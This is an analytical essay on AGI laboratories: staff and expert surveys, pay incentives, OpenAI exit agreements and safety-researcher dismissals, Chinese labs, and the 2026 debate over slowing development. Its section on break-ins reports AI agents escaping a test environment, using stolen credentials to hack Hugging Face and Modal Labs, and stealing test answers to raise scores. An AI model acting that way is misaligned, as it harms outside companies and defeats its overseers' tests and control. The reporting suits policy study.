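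In Grace's 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Alexander points out that most of the respondents were academics with no tie to an AI company. He cites this against the theory that companies invented the danger to advertise their products, and it is good evidence. His claim that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders is harder to establish, because nobody gave the same questions to a representative sample of lab employees.

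*Visions, Values, Voices* (Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 4,000 published AI researchers on a broader range of subjects. The researchers were more likely than the British public to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but they shared many of the public's worries, for example about disinformation. Their worries are more informative than their optimism, because people who have spent their careers on a technology tend to like it.

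All these surveys depend on who replies, and only about 15 per cent of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 did. Respondents may also be AI experts who don't know the arguments about its risks. Severin Field (2025) questioned 111 AI experts and found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that nearly any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is basic to the thinking of the safety community from which Anthropic recruited its first staff.

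### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and a sample of US adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but had very different expectations for the next few years.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
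| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Growth of the US economy in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The researchers calculated the economic growth figures in the last row by feeding each respondent's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so the figures depend on the model as well as on the respondents' beliefs.

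The two samples also differ in ways that affect the comparison. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll, and Anthropic didn't weight their replies. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, weighted to match the population. The adults could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. The analysis excluded the "don't know" answers, which made up between 12 and 21 per cent of the adults' replies, depending on the question. If the Nobel question was typical, the share of all adults who expected such a discovery was between 31 and 34 per cent, rather than 39. Counting the "don't know" answers would therefore widen the gap a little, and nothing in the method could plausibly close it.

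The employees were answering their own employer and may have known that it would publish the results, but not all of their answers were flattering to the company. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups have different experience of what AI can do but don't seem to have different theories of the job market.

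In 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said it felt like “coming to work every day to put myself out of a job”, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*.

The public shares some of the labs' hopes. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48 per cent put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other hope. But 64 per cent feared job losses. Sun adds that a universal basic income polls badly because most Americans want to work, so many other people would rather not have the life of leisure that many researchers look forward to.

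### Pay, housing and the drain from elsewhere

AI companies pay partly in shares, and believing in AGI can make those shares seem more valuable relative to a person's other earnings. A researcher who could earn $200,000 a year elsewhere for thirty years would make $6 million in total, three times the value of an offer of $2 million in shares. If she becomes convinced that AI will make her skills worthless in five years, she will expect to earn only $1 million elsewhere, half the value of the shares. So a lab that persuades people its forecasts are right also makes its job offers harder to refuse. This can influence people who aren't greedy, especially if they have children.

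Work and social life reinforce the effect. Built In, a recruitment site, describes very high pay at Anthropic along with long weeks and a risk of burnout, though its summary doesn't show how many employees feel this way. Sun's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, observed that many people in the AI community live together, read the same books and go to the same parties. Someone who works late and goes home to housemates in the same industry will rarely hear from anyone who thinks the whole project is a mistake. Weber found San Francisco's entrepreneurs in 2026 younger and more obsessed with money than ever.

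Universities lose people as a result. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2024) found that in 2011 about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went to universities and about 41 per cent to companies. By 2022, 20 per cent went to universities and 71 per cent to companies. These figures cover all companies, so they don't show how many went to frontier labs. Sun has more specific but much weaker evidence from a friend studying AI at Berkeley, who told her that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early for jobs at the labs, and that students were choosing dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. If many students do this, the labs influence university research without funding it.

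Sun worries more about writers and policy researchers than about safety engineers, who can do good work inside a company. A journalist or policy advocate on a lab's payroll can't credibly criticise it, and Sun has watched many independent people in her own circle take such jobs. Funders also lose staff to the labs. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was going to help design Claude's character. He spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

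Beginners may now find it harder to get jobs at the labs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior posts made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and managers were looking more for judgment and independence than for the ability to write code.

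### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet about the company. In May of that year Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention the agreement itself. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, which by Alexander's account could have cost him $2 million.

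Altman apologised, saying that he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and had Altman's signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Within weeks, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

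Few former employees criticised OpenAI in public before May 2024, but this is poor evidence that they were content, since under these agreements many risked losing millions of dollars by speaking out. Kokotajlo's refusal is much better evidence of what he believed, because he expected it to cost him money.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed an incident, disclosed in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

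OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information “outside established company procedures”, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It hasn't said what the information was.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired deny wrongdoing. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter to OpenAI's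 safety bodies, the three wrote that how the company had talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues “afraid to speak” (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

The two accounts could both be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule while trying to make AI safer, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule more strictly because the subject was embarrassing. To tell what happened, one would need to know what the researchers shared and how OpenAI treats employees who are equally careless with information about, say, a product launch. OpenAI has the evidence on both points. Every AI company needs to keep some secrets, since a leaked model could do a lot of harm, but an outside investigation isn't worth much if employees are unsure what they may tell the investigators.

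### Selected or persuaded

The labs could be full of people who believe in AGI because they hire believers, persuade the people they hire, or lose those who disagree. Anthropic tries to hire believers. Every candidate has a culture interview, which only employees with special training may conduct, according to the management blog post *Mission as Management*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that one question is about putting the mission ahead of the future share price. Candidates can guess the answer Anthropic wants, and Dario Amodei has reportedly doubted whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

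Dario Amodei also works hard at persuasion. The *Washington Post* reports that he leads Anthropic through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests" (summarised in Slashdot, *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Rough arithmetic suggests that persuasion over many years can't be the main explanation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky estimates half of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than about nine months. Suppose the same was true of the employees who answered the August survey. Even if all of the longer-serving half expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, at least 82 per cent of the newcomers must have expected it too for the total to reach 91 per cent. Those newcomers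 would have either arrived with that belief or acquired it within about nine months.

Employees may have formed this view by using the technology. People who use the best models all day see what those models can do sooner than the public does, so the company may not need to persuade them. Their forecast may also be right. When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated its public survey in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39 to 44 per cent in a month, though none of them had been through a culture interview.

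For the founders, the evidence points clearly to selection. Alexander has found a record of Amodei debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before he had a job in technology and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. At least for Amodei, this also answers a suspicion Sun raises, that some executives only pretend to care about safety because the researchers they want to hire do care. No comparable record exists for most of those who joined later.

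Departures change the mix of views in a lab even when nobody changes their mind. Kokotajlo and Anthropic's Jacob Coxon left because they thought their employers were handling AGI recklessly, not because they doubted it was coming. In a lab of 100 people who all expect AGI, 30 might think the lab should slow down. If half of those 30 resign, support for slowing down falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent, while everyone left still expects AGI.

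Some people who leave a lab become its critics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Surveying the same people when they apply, a year after they join and after they leave would show how much each process matters. Anthropic already surveys its staff and could start with its next group of recruits.

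## AGI laboratories in China, 2023 to 2026

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic moved in overlapping circles, and many of them had read the same futurists. Chinese founders mostly came from outside those circles, so comparing the two groups is one way to check how much the Californian background matters. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese engineers read American papers and saw what ChatGPT could do.

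### A trading firm's research laboratory

Liang Wenfeng studied artificial intelligence at Zhejiang University and made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer model. He began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). One business partner remembered "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted to link 10,000 chips together and couldn't explain why, beyond saying that it would change the game. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and a month later Liang founded DeepSeek.

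Fortune also mentions that regulators were pressuring firms like High-Flyer, which gave Liang a reason to look for other work. That may explain the timing, but it doesn't explain very well why he chose AGI over something he could sell sooner. His own explanation, in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), was that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could try next.

In a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said he thought AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come in our lifetimes. DeepSeek's mission statement was about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, and didn't mention safety, competition or the fate of humanity. The statement comes unusually close to treating AGI as an open question, though Liang also had 10,000 advanced chips with which to pursue it.

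DeepSeek hired mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. Nobody on the team behind its V2 model had come back to China from overseas. Liang said the company had no fixed departments and that anyone with an idea could use the training chips without asking permission. Managers assigned more people and chips once an idea showed promise.

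DeepSeek also published its methods and released its models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so anybody could run or modify them. Liang argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, and that researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open source “more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one”. Sutskever had also valued openness for recruitment, but he was already planning to end it. Liang said DeepSeek would not become closed, and it was still releasing its models openly in 2026.

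### Why DeepSeek took outside money

Liang said in 2024 that he had no plans to raise funds. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was export bans on advanced chips. Two years later he raised about 150 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion) in six months.

The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), attributes DeepSeek's decision to seek outside investment mainly to staff departures. Of the nearly 300 people credited on the report for its V4 model, ten had left, including a central figure in DeepSeek's first large model. Larger companies were offering cash, while DeepSeek's employees held share options with no market price. Selling shares to outsiders would establish a price. The Information gives another reason in a June 2026 headline, that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" the company. Both explanations could be true, since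 a company that fears falling behind needs both researchers and chips.

Liang himself invested about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan raised in the first round, and he kept more than 75 per cent of the company after both rounds. According to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), most outside investors in the first round invested through partnerships that Liang controls and got no votes. So competition forced him to accept investors, but he was rich enough to choose the terms. Demis Hassabis had no such choice when he sold DeepMind. He resigned from Google in August 2026.

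Minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified the minutes, but that Liang was annoyed enough by the coverage to suspend the second funding round for a time. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the minutes as genuine. In them, Liang calls AGI the company's "main quest" and says that assigned tasks should take no more than half of an employee's working time. Researchers rarely work overtime, which is unusual in Chinese technology companies. At one point in 2025, DeepSeek was putting so little effort into its consumer products that it considered closing them, which suggests that making money was not its only aim.

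### Moonshot AI and Alibaba

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, has much closer American connections. ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* describes his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and his time at Google Brain and Meta. In 2024 he said Moonshot combined OpenAI's "technology idealism" with the "business philosophy" of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", and in AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, Yang compares AGI to that unseen side.

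Alibaba had been an online shopping company for a quarter of a century before its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that “our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI”. In a speech that September, which Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives in full, he called AGI inevitable and only a beginning. He described three stages of AI. In the first, it learns from people; in the second, it assists them by using tools; in the third, it would learn directly from the physical world, improve itself and surpass them. He said AGI would free people from 80 per cent of routine work, and superintelligence would cure diseases and make interstellar travel possible. Alibaba would spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years.

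| | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's background | Chinese university, then a hedge fund | Tsinghua University, an American doctorate, American AI laboratories | One of Alibaba's 18 founders |
| Early money for AI | Liang's trading firm | Investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Stated approach | AGI research before products | AGI research together with a consumer business | AGI and superintelligence, sold through its cloud |
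| Flagship model's weights, late 2026 | Open | Open | Closed |

Wu's case is the easiest to explain by money. Afra argues in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* that Wu is a believer, and ChinaTalk's editor, who introduces the article, also found him sincere. But the editor thinks that Alibaba's share price, which rose on its cloud growth and spending plans, probably explains more of the change in tone. Alibaba sells computing, so forecasting endless demand for it also promotes the company's business. Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known founder, sounded different in April 2025, when he told staff that they were not trying to make machines more like humans and that technology should serve people, according to Fortune.

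Wu had also argued that open models would create far more value than closed ones, and said that Alibaba's Qwen models would be the "Android" of the AI era. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that fourteen months later Alibaba kept the weights of its new flagship closed, unlike those of earlier flagships. Alibaba apparently treated openness as a strategy it could drop.

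### What the chip limits rewarded

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Liang estimated in 2024 that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data. Under the 2020 scaling law, a company that doesn't compensate for this fourfold disadvantage would train a model with a prediction error (loss) about 7 per cent higher. It could make up the difference by buying four times as many chips. If export restrictions prevent that, it has to use its chips more efficiently.

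DeepSeek's best-known efficiency technique is multi-head latent attention, which it introduced with V2 in May 2024. A language model generates each token, a word or part of a word, using information stored about all the earlier ones. For each earlier token it stores a "key", used to calculate how relevant that token is now, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on. In every layer, it stores separate keys and values for each of many "heads", parts of the network that detect different relationships between tokens. With a long text, this store can fill much of a chip's memory.

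DeepSeek's method compresses the keys and values of all the heads in a layer into one much shorter list of numbers. The model stores only that list and uses it to recover what each head needs. During training, it learns to compress without losing much that matters. According to ChinaTalk, the method uses 5 to 13 per cent as much memory as the standard design, so a chip that had room for the stored keys and values of ten long conversations would now have room for those of 77 to 200.

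V2 cost users one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and it set off a price war in China. The new attention method helped make the low price possible, as did a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network.

The evidence that the export limits caused all this is only suggestive. American companies also have a financial reason to make models cheaper, and the attention method began as one young researcher's personal interest before a team spent months getting it to work. DeepSeek's freedom to pursue an unusual idea may have mattered as much as its shortage of chips.

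Chinese companies also got round the limits. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese reporting, includes a report that big technology companies were increasingly buying export-controlled Nvidia chips directly. In the leaked minutes, Liang says DeepSeek can obtain some "noncompliant chips" and buys from the Chinese company Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry. DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but 虎嗅网 reports that Huawei could at first provide only about 16,000.

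### The engineering state

Dan Wang, a technology analyst who lived in China for several years, calls the country an engineering state in his 2025 book *Breakneck*. He argues that its leaders try to solve most problems by building, while America is a lawyerly society that is better at stopping things. In 2002, all nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership, had trained as engineers. Wang credits the engineering state with building high-speed railways but criticizes it for treating people as a material to be shaped, as in the one-child policy and the Covid lockdowns.

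Critics object that lawyers also dominated American politics when the country was building railways and motorways. Wang answers that American lawyers shifted in the 1960s from making deals to bringing lawsuits and writing regulations. Another objection is that one-party rule explains more than the leaders' training does, because a government without independent courts can build quickly whatever its members studied. China kept building after 2012, when only two of the seven members appointed to the Standing Committee were engineers, which supports this objection.

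Wang's thesis fits the AGI laboratories rather poorly. No ministry planned DeepSeek. The state's AI investment fund invested three years after the company was founded and contributed only 1 billion of the 51 billion yuan raised in the first round, although it received voting rights. Alibaba spends more on AI than any other Chinese company, but its budget is small beside those of the largest American cloud companies, so in this industry the United States, Wang's "lawyerly society", has so far built more. The thesis is more useful for explaining the Chinese government's own priorities.

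### Official policy

In April 2023, the same month as High-Flyer's announcement, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI. Depending on the translation, readers abroad can interpret the statement as describing an AGI programme or an ordinary industrial policy.

The "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It covers industry, science, health care and government. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in a passage that Afra quotes that the plan “doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes”. The plan is mostly about deploying roughly the present kind of AI.

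Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told NBC News in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government have long been interested in AGI. She added that the interest was mainly among smaller start-ups such as DeepSeek. Some American commentators conclude that China cares only about applications, a view Toner called "wrong".

The government can still influence those start-ups through the stock market. In June 2026 the Shanghai exchange issued rules that let AI model developers list before they make a profit. According to 字母榜, a company must have released at least one large model and deployed it at scale, and must disclose figures such as user numbers. DeepSeek plans to list there in 2027, so it will need the customers it once considered dropping, though it can keep AGI as its goal.

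### The position in December 2026

Moonshot had the strongest Chinese open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points in independent testing by Artificial Analysis when it launched in October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and OpenAI's and Google's best models had 53. American companies have released better models since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models take to match closed models' scores, and put Kimi 93 days behind on 3 December. The comparison covers only released models, so the gap to the models American companies use internally may be larger.

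Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $50 billion. DeepSeek had released the code it uses to run one of its models on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Training models on those chips is harder, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes DeepSeek's next model as the crucial test.

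### Shared, borrowed and local features

Some features these companies share seem to come from the engineering problem itself. Liang calls mathematics and code natural testing grounds for AGI, "somewhat like Go", for much the same reason that Hassabis chose games. Training a machine by reward requires a score. The companies also face the high cost of chips, which led even Liang to seek investors.

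The technical approach looks more borrowed. Song-Chun Zhu, who left a professorship in Los Angeles to run a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, argued in January 2025 that China should try modelling human thought and learning from small amounts of data. Yuan (2025) reports in *Song-Chun Zhu* that Zhu described the race as a struggle over who controls the narrative. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba nevertheless built large language models, as OpenAI had. In his speech, Wu also measured progress by the jump from high-school to doctoral level, much as Aschenbrenner had.

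DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba show that people can pursue AGI seriously without a transhumanist movement behind them. It is unclear whether anyone in China would have started without the American example, because DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded, and Alibaba made AGI its goal, after ChatGPT was released. The best evidence of an independent start is that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, was buying chips in 2021, but GPT-3 was already out by then.

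DeepSeek's reliance on researchers trained entirely in China and its support for Chinese chips are more local, and the lack of public argument about catastrophe may be too. Afra finds no Chinese equivalent of Yudkowsky, but recalls that regulators halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate after Jack Ma criticised them in 2020, and that many founders have since been afraid of saying the wrong thing. Their public silence is therefore poor evidence of what they think. If the minutes of Liang's private meeting with investors are accurate, the dangers of AGI didn't come up in four hours.

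## The dispute over the pace of development, 2023 to 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of several American AGI companies publicly asked for slower progress. In 2023, most of them had ignored a request to stop for six months, although they were already saying that AI might cause human extinction.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk, who had registered an AI company two weeks earlier. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for far too little.

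No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the March 2023 open letter calling for one. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause. In May 2023, he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their laboratories continued development even though all three had acknowledged this risk. Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, and nobody had a way to check whether a rival had stopped.

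In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause “made little sense” in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to learning human psychology from bacteria, since the models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent. That's a fair point about laboratory research, but the letter had proposed that developers and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. Amodei was still asking for something similar in 2026.

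### An option to slow down

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By then, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

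In a post, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, said they wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). They did not offer to stop anything yet. They said labs would first need a way to verify what rivals around the world were doing, so that nobody could secretly use a slowdown to get ahead. Without that, they argued, the least cautious developers would catch up.

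OpenAI had published a different view the day before. It said that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules, and that no single lab should decide the pace of innovation. In practice the two companies were fairly close, since neither proposed to slow down by itself.

### The break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, in a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected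 the incident to its testing. Axios reports that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

Nobody had told the agents to attack either company. Stealing the answers was a way to get a higher score, an extreme case of a metric failing to measure what it was meant to. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt “viscerally”.

Other labs reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that the environment was real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

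### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website lists 1,171 signatories. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people can understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was for Washington to back international work on methods and institutions that would let people control how fast automated AI research advances.

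The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google's Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

They did not ask any company to slow down, and named no speed limit, danger threshold or deadline. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to “don't want a pause” but want the option of one. Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that “we must coordinate to slow down the race”. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

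Signing did not immediately require the companies to give anything up, so it is weaker evidence of belief than a delay would be. Washington did have the power to intervene. Nolan reports that over the previous two months, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But U.S. officials had few published rules for doing this, and no other country had agreed to do the same.

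### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon brought the argument to a much larger audience when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to win the race. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's office chat. He was fairly hopeful about agreements between American labs but less hopeful about a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked other researchers not to rely on the belief, common among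 lab staff, that somebody will build AGI anyway.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and added that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

### Amodei's plan

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he wrote that developers had to slow down. In January, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he had called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because the recipe for building it was so simple and authoritarian countries would keep going.

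He said two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but he thought a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could cause catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

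His plan had three steps.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

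Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did. Amodei did not want to halt training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spent the time on alignment.

### Agreement about the direction

Several of Dario Amodei's rivals backed him within days. Huamani (2026) collected their replies in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Musk, who considers AGI a greater risk than nuclear weapons, posted "Dario is right". Hassabis said the details needed work but the direction was correct. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Altman had told OpenAI's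 staff the company was considering slowing down.

They agreed much less about who should decide. Hassabis wanted a standards body, probably funded by the industry and modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. OpenAI favoured national rules and compatible international ones. Musk thought officials lacked the technical knowledge, and suggested that competitors spend a week or two examining each new model because they have an incentive to find its faults. They would also have an incentive to report faults that don't exist, since delaying a rival's model helps them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed deliberate pacing but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

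### The case for leaving it to each company

Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, although his chief scientist had signed the July statement. He argued that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, partly because it faced “significant liability” for harm, and that it could slow down whenever it needed to. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that market forces were enough and that “we don't need any new laws”. He thought a company should wait until it was confident in its product. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, dismissed the alarm as a political ploy by the biggest companies. Like Marc Andreessen in his manifesto, all three thought holding the technology back was the larger danger.

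Liability discourages carelessness, but a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about the part of a disaster that it could never pay for. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough. The market argument relies on customers refusing bad products, which they can't do when a product isn't for sale. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

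Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, traces much of the dispute to how fast people expect AI to improve. If progress is gradual, a company can notice problems and fix them one at a time, which is roughly what Zuckerberg proposes, but it may not have the chance if AI is about to automate its own development.

### The coordination problem

Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had slowed down. Whether this describes the labs depends on how much they fear a catastrophe.

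Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. They share it equally if they move at the same speed. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. A catastrophe destroys the prize. If both slow down, they have a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, so each can expect 0.9 × 50, or 45. The last two columns also subtract the company's other losses from a catastrophe, such as the lives of the people who run it.

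| This company | Its rival | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff, prize only | Payoff, catastrophe costs 100 | Payoff, catastrophe costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 10% | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| Races | Slows | 30% | 56 | 26 | −4 |
| Slows | Races | 30% | 14 | −16 | −46 |
| Races | Races | 40% | 30 | −10 | −50 |

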